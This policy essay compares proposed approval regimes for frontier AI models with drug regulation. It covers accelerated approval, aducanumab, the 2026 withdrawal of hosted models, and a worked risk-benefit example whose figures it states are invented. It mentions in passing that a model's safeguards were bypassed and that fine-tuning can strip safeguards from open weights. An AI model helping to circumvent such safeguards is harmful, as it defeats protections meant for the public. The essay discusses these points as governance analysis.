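The British Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) compared general-purpose models with the riskiest class of medical devices and concluded that the models needed similar oversight. Developers would have to pass an approval gate before wide release. Because nobody had agreed how to measure a model's safety, the gate would at first mainly test how open developers were. They would hand over documentation, outside audits and the results of small supervised trials, which the regulator would use to work out what to ask for. Once regulators had agreed on standard tests, models would have to meet fixed safety thresholds. A company that wanted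 to use an approved model in a critical setting, such as a power grid, would also need the energy regulator's permission.

*Certified Safe* follows aircraft certification and is stricter from the start. An imagined Federal AI Administration would have to authorise the training of any model above a set amount of computing power, and could pause training if the model turned out far more capable than the developer had predicted. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer would write a list of requirements for that model, and the regulator would approve release only after finding that the developer had met every one. The Airbus A380, for example, had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard aircraft rules, including one for the stairs between its decks. The AI model's certificate would cover only a stated form of release, so a developer that failed a requirement could change the model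 or ask for a narrower release.

In 2026 the heads of three leading companies proposed their own designs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likened Amodei's to the aviation regulator and OpenAI chief Sam Altman's to the international nuclear agency. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis based his on the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model, open or closed, would have to pass them before release in the United States.

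Anthropic's framework starts from the opposite presumption and lets a model go on sale unless the agency finds one of four violations, such as a missing report. One suggested safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in another framework from June 2026. That framework requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, to evaluate each model before release, but CAISI cannot block the release. The developer can also go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, so models would get through if the agency were too understaffed to finish on time.

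| Design | What the regulator must find | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe before sale* | At first, adequate disclosure and exploratory evidence; later, that the model meets safety thresholds | The developer has not made its case |
| *Certified Safe* | That the model meets every requirement for a stated form of release | No certificate |
| Hassabis | Nothing at first; later, that the model passes the standard tests | Depends on how the tests are scored |
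| Anthropic | Nothing before release; a listed violation before it can act | The model can stay on sale |

None of these designs requires a regulator to find that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls for a "risk-benefit balance", but its 16 recommendations include no method for striking one. Adding such a test is harder when approval comes before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators might eventually require a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe. At that stage nobody can measure what the model will be good for, so a regulator could apply a risk ceiling but could hardly weigh benefits against risks.

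### Approval on incomplete evidence

Drug regulators also have to decide before they know enough, so they have developed several kinds of conditional approval. Under US accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" (FDA, *Project Confirm*). The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. According to Policy & Medicine (2025), neither the FDA nor federal law defines "reasonably likely".

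The dispute over aducanumab (Aduhelm), an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, centered on that phrase. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because early results suggested that both would fail. When more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, mostly without symptoms.

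In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted that the one favourable trial of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, was not enough to show that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June anyway, and gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. The agency had first judged the drug by whether it slowed patients' decline, but based the approval on evidence that it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

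RAPS reported that the health department's inspector general announced a review that August, citing allegations of scientific disputes inside the FDA and too close a relationship with industry. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, offered only limited coverage of aducanumab. Biogen took the drug off the market in January 2024, when alternatives were available, according to AJMC (2025). The company also ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody found out whether the drug helped patients.

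The HHS inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 drugs and raised concerns about three, including aducanumab. Investigators had picked ten of the 24 because people had already complained about them, so the result doesn't mean one in eight accelerated approvals is doubtful.

The European Union requires more at the outset for conditional authorisation. The EMA must find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, that it meets an unmet need, that the company will probably be able to supply the missing data, and that the benefit of having the drug now outweighs the risk of deciding without those data. The authorisation lapses after a year unless the authorities renew it. The EMA's experts recommended refusing aducanumab in December 2021.

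In a declared emergency, the FDA can apply an even lower standard. It must have reasonable grounds to believe that a product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that patients have no adequate approved alternative. It authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for Covid-19 patients under this standard on 28 March 2020, and revoked the authorisation on 15 June, when better evidence suggested that the drug didn't work.

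| | What the regulator must find about benefit | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | An effect on a surrogate that probably predicts benefit | The company gives up the approval, or the FDA withdraws it |
| EU conditional authorisation | A positive balance, and early access worth more than the missing data | It lapses after a year unless renewed |
| US emergency use | The product may work, and its benefits outweigh its risks | The emergency ends, or the FDA revokes permission |

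All of these schemes depend on the regulator's ability to withdraw the product, which limits the harm if an early approval turns out to be a mistake. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023), William Schultz, one of the organisers, spoke of the tension between giving patients a drug quickly and taking the time to learn whether it works.

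Withdrawal can be slow. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency didn't remove the drug until April 2023. Companies also have little reason to hurry with a trial that could end their sales. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* describes continuing concern that many of these trials finish late. Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Accelerated approval* that Congress has since given the FDA more power over the trials and new procedures for withdrawing drugs.

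Any early approval of a frontier model would resemble accelerated approval of a drug, because tests of dangerous capabilities are also surrogate endpoints. Testers can measure whether a model helps volunteers break into a practice network, but the regulator cares about attacks on real hospitals and banks, which it will learn about only after release. It would therefore need a way to keep measuring and a way to withdraw the model.

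### Taking back a model

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could get a hosted model withdrawn after release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by removing both models for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

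The government acted faster than any drug recall, but it had no agreed test for using its power. Its letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and it replied that rival models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. It argued that recalling every model on those grounds would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders couldn't compare its argument with the government's reasoning. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticised the lack of a binding process and noted that allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

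A regulator that approves a hosted model provisionally should announce in advance what would make it withdraw approval, because the more people come to depend on the model, the more a withdrawal harms them and the more reluctant the regulator will be to order one. Switching off a model also prevents only future misuse, so anyone who has already copied down a weapon design would still have it.

Downloadable weights can't have a conditional approval of this kind, because nobody can recall them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that users can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training, and can weaken them by accident. A licence that forbids misuse is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which a developer may release a model more openly after demonstrating safety.

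A regulator could, for example, require a year of hosted use before a developer publishes the weights. That year would show what customers do with the model, but it would understate the danger of publication, because those customers faced safeguards and knew the company could watch them. Testers would therefore also have to study the model with its safeguards removed. The regulator would need most of its evidence before publication, because publication could not be undone.

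### An illustration with four options

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has a model with strong hacking skills, and the disaster in question is a cyberattack that does $1 trillion of damage. The regulator estimates the yearly marginal benefit and marginal risk of each form of release. The net value is

benefit − (probability × $1 trillion)

| Option | Yearly benefit | Yearly probability of disaster | Expected loss | Net value |
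|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selected defenders only | $5 billion | 0.01% | $0.1 billion | +$4.9 billion |
| General access with safeguards | $40 billion | 0.5% | $5 billion | +$35 billion |
| Open weights | $50 billion | 6% | $60 billion | −$10 billion |

A regulator that simply balanced benefit against risk would choose general access. With a risk ceiling of 0.1% a year, it could approve only the release to defenders. It would then give up $35 billion a year in benefits to avoid $4.9 billion in expected losses, a net loss of $30.1 billion. That makes sense if the regulator believes the disaster is more than seven times as likely as estimated, or more than seven times as bad as its assigned dollar value.

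The next table changes all the probabilities together and keeps the benefits the same. Net values are in billions of dollars.

| Probabilities | Defenders only | General access | Open weights | Balancing picks | A 0.1% ceiling leaves, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the estimates | +4.99 | +39.5 | +44 | Open weights | General access |
| As estimated | +4.9 | +35 | −10 | General access | Defenders only |
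| Five times as high | +4.5 | +15 | −250 | General access | Defenders only |
| Ten times as high | +4 | −10 | −550 | Defenders only | Defenders only |

Release to defenders beats holding the model back in every row, so a regulator could rule out holding it back without knowing which row is right. Release to defenders would remain the better of the two until its own risk reached 0.5%, which is 50 times the estimate. General access is the best choice unless the estimates are more than seven times too low or more than five and a half times too high. Open weights are the best choice only in the most optimistic row.

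The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If the disaster were the $13 trillion epidemic from the earlier example and the probabilities stayed the same, general access would have a net value of −$25 billion and release to defenders a net value of +$3.7 billion. Balancing and the ceiling would then lead to the same decision.

A regulator could also combine the two methods by ruling out every form of release above the risk ceiling and then choosing the most valuable of the rest. The nuclear regulator similarly insists on basic protection before it considers costs. With a ceiling of 1% a year, the regulator would choose general access, but a ceiling of 0.1% would rule that option out.

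### What should happen when the regulator isn't sure?

The estimate of 0.5% for general access may conceal two very different possibilities. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the safeguards work and the yearly risk is 0.1%, and a 5% chance that they have a serious hole and the risk is 8.1%. The average is still 0.5%. If testers could find out which is true, the regulator would allow general access in the first case and only defenders in the second. The expected net value would be

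(0.95 × $39 billion) + (0.05 × $4.9 billion) = $37.3 billion a year

which is $2.3 billion more than approving general access without testing.

If only defenders had the model during the tests, the delay would cost the other users about $89 million a day. A review that settled the question would pay for itself over the first year if it took less than about 26 days, or over two years if it took less than 52 and the model stayed in use that long. Hassabis's suggested 30 days is therefore sensible in this example, provided the tests can find the hole. If they can't, a 26-day review would cost $2.3 billion and bring no benefit.

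The burden of proof decides what happens if the tests are inconclusive. Suppose the ceiling on risk is 1%. If the developer must show that the risk is below 1%, it has to keep access limited to the defenders, because it can't rule out a risk of 8.1%. If the regulator must show that the risk is above 1%, general access goes ahead on the same evidence. *Safe before sale* and *Certified Safe* put the burden on the developer, as drug law does, while Anthropic's framework mostly puts it on the regulator. The developer knows more about its model and can pay for more tests, which is a good reason to start by putting the burden on the developer.

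A regulator could require more proof of benefit for a wider release. A developer that wanted to supply only a few hundred security teams might have to show very little, but one that wanted general access would have to show that the other users gained enough to justify the extra risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. A regulator could ask for a similar case for the benefits, including trials that compare the new model with the old one on the most important uses.

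Benefit and risk need to be measured against the same comparator. Suppose a rival already offers the public an equally skilled model, so that general access to this one would add only $4 billion of benefit and 0.05% of risk, valued at $0.5 billion. Its net value would be $3.5 billion. If a developer measured the benefit against last year's models ($40 billion) but the risk against today's, the model would appear to be worth $39.5 billion. Existing models are the right comparator for a single decision, but the regulator would also need a fixed baseline to catch a gradual build-up of risk.

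Risk assessors should report a range as well as a best guess. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that AI test results often carry unreported uncertainty. A regulator could require the top of the credible range to fall below the risk ceiling, then weigh the best guess against the benefits. This would be strict about disasters without weighing every release as if the worst estimate were true. But someone must decide which estimates are credible, or a single extreme estimate could block every model.

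The right answer will also change after approval. General access becomes safer if the defenders repair most of the flaws, and more dangerous if somebody builds software that makes the model a better hacker. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that one-off certification fails for systems that change between measurements. *Certified Safe* would repeat the capability tests after release but wouldn't make certificates expire. Hassabis would update the tests themselves, perhaps every quarter, and Anthropic would have developers report on risk at least every six months.

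With an expiry date, the regulator doesn't have to win a fight to end a bad approval, as it did with Makena. A year, the term of a European conditional authorisation, is too long for a product that may be obsolete in 15 months. Three to six months would fit better, with an immediate review if testers find a way around the safeguards or a criminal uses the model in a serious attack. The regulator would have to renew on time, though. In the example, if general access lapsed for two weeks because the regulator was slow, the other users would lose about $1.3 billion in benefits.

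### Is the table too precise?

Nobody can measure a 0.5% chance of a disaster that has never happened. In a table, the estimate may look as solid as a drug's rate of side effects, and officials who are short of time may treat it that way. If a regulator sets a ceiling of 0.1%, it will probably receive many estimates just below that. *Certified Safe* makes a related criticism of its own method, warning that very specific requirements can create "an illusion of safety assurance" while missing something important.

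These are good reasons to publish ranges, to show how the answer changes, and to let officials depart from the calculation if they explain why, but they are weaker reasons to leave the numbers out. A regulator that approves general access has judged, even if only implicitly, that the benefits are worth the risk. If it writes down a probability of 0.5%, a critic can ask where the figure came from and work out that the decision would change at about 3.5%. The two sides then only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below 3.5%.

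When Fable 5 was withdrawn, the government published neither the risk it feared nor the benefits it was suspending. Anthropic argued that the danger was no greater than that of existing models, and outsiders could not tell whether officials disagreed about the facts or wanted a wider margin of safety. With aducanumab, the FDA at least had to name its surrogate endpoint, so outsiders could challenge the claim that less amyloid meant slower decline.

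A regulator's numbers help only if other people can examine how it reached them, which is difficult when the evidence includes unrepaired software flaws. Anthropic proposes that someone who reads a company's public risk report should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the risk as someone who has seen all of the company's information. A regulator could hold itself to that standard for both the $40 billion and the 0.5%.
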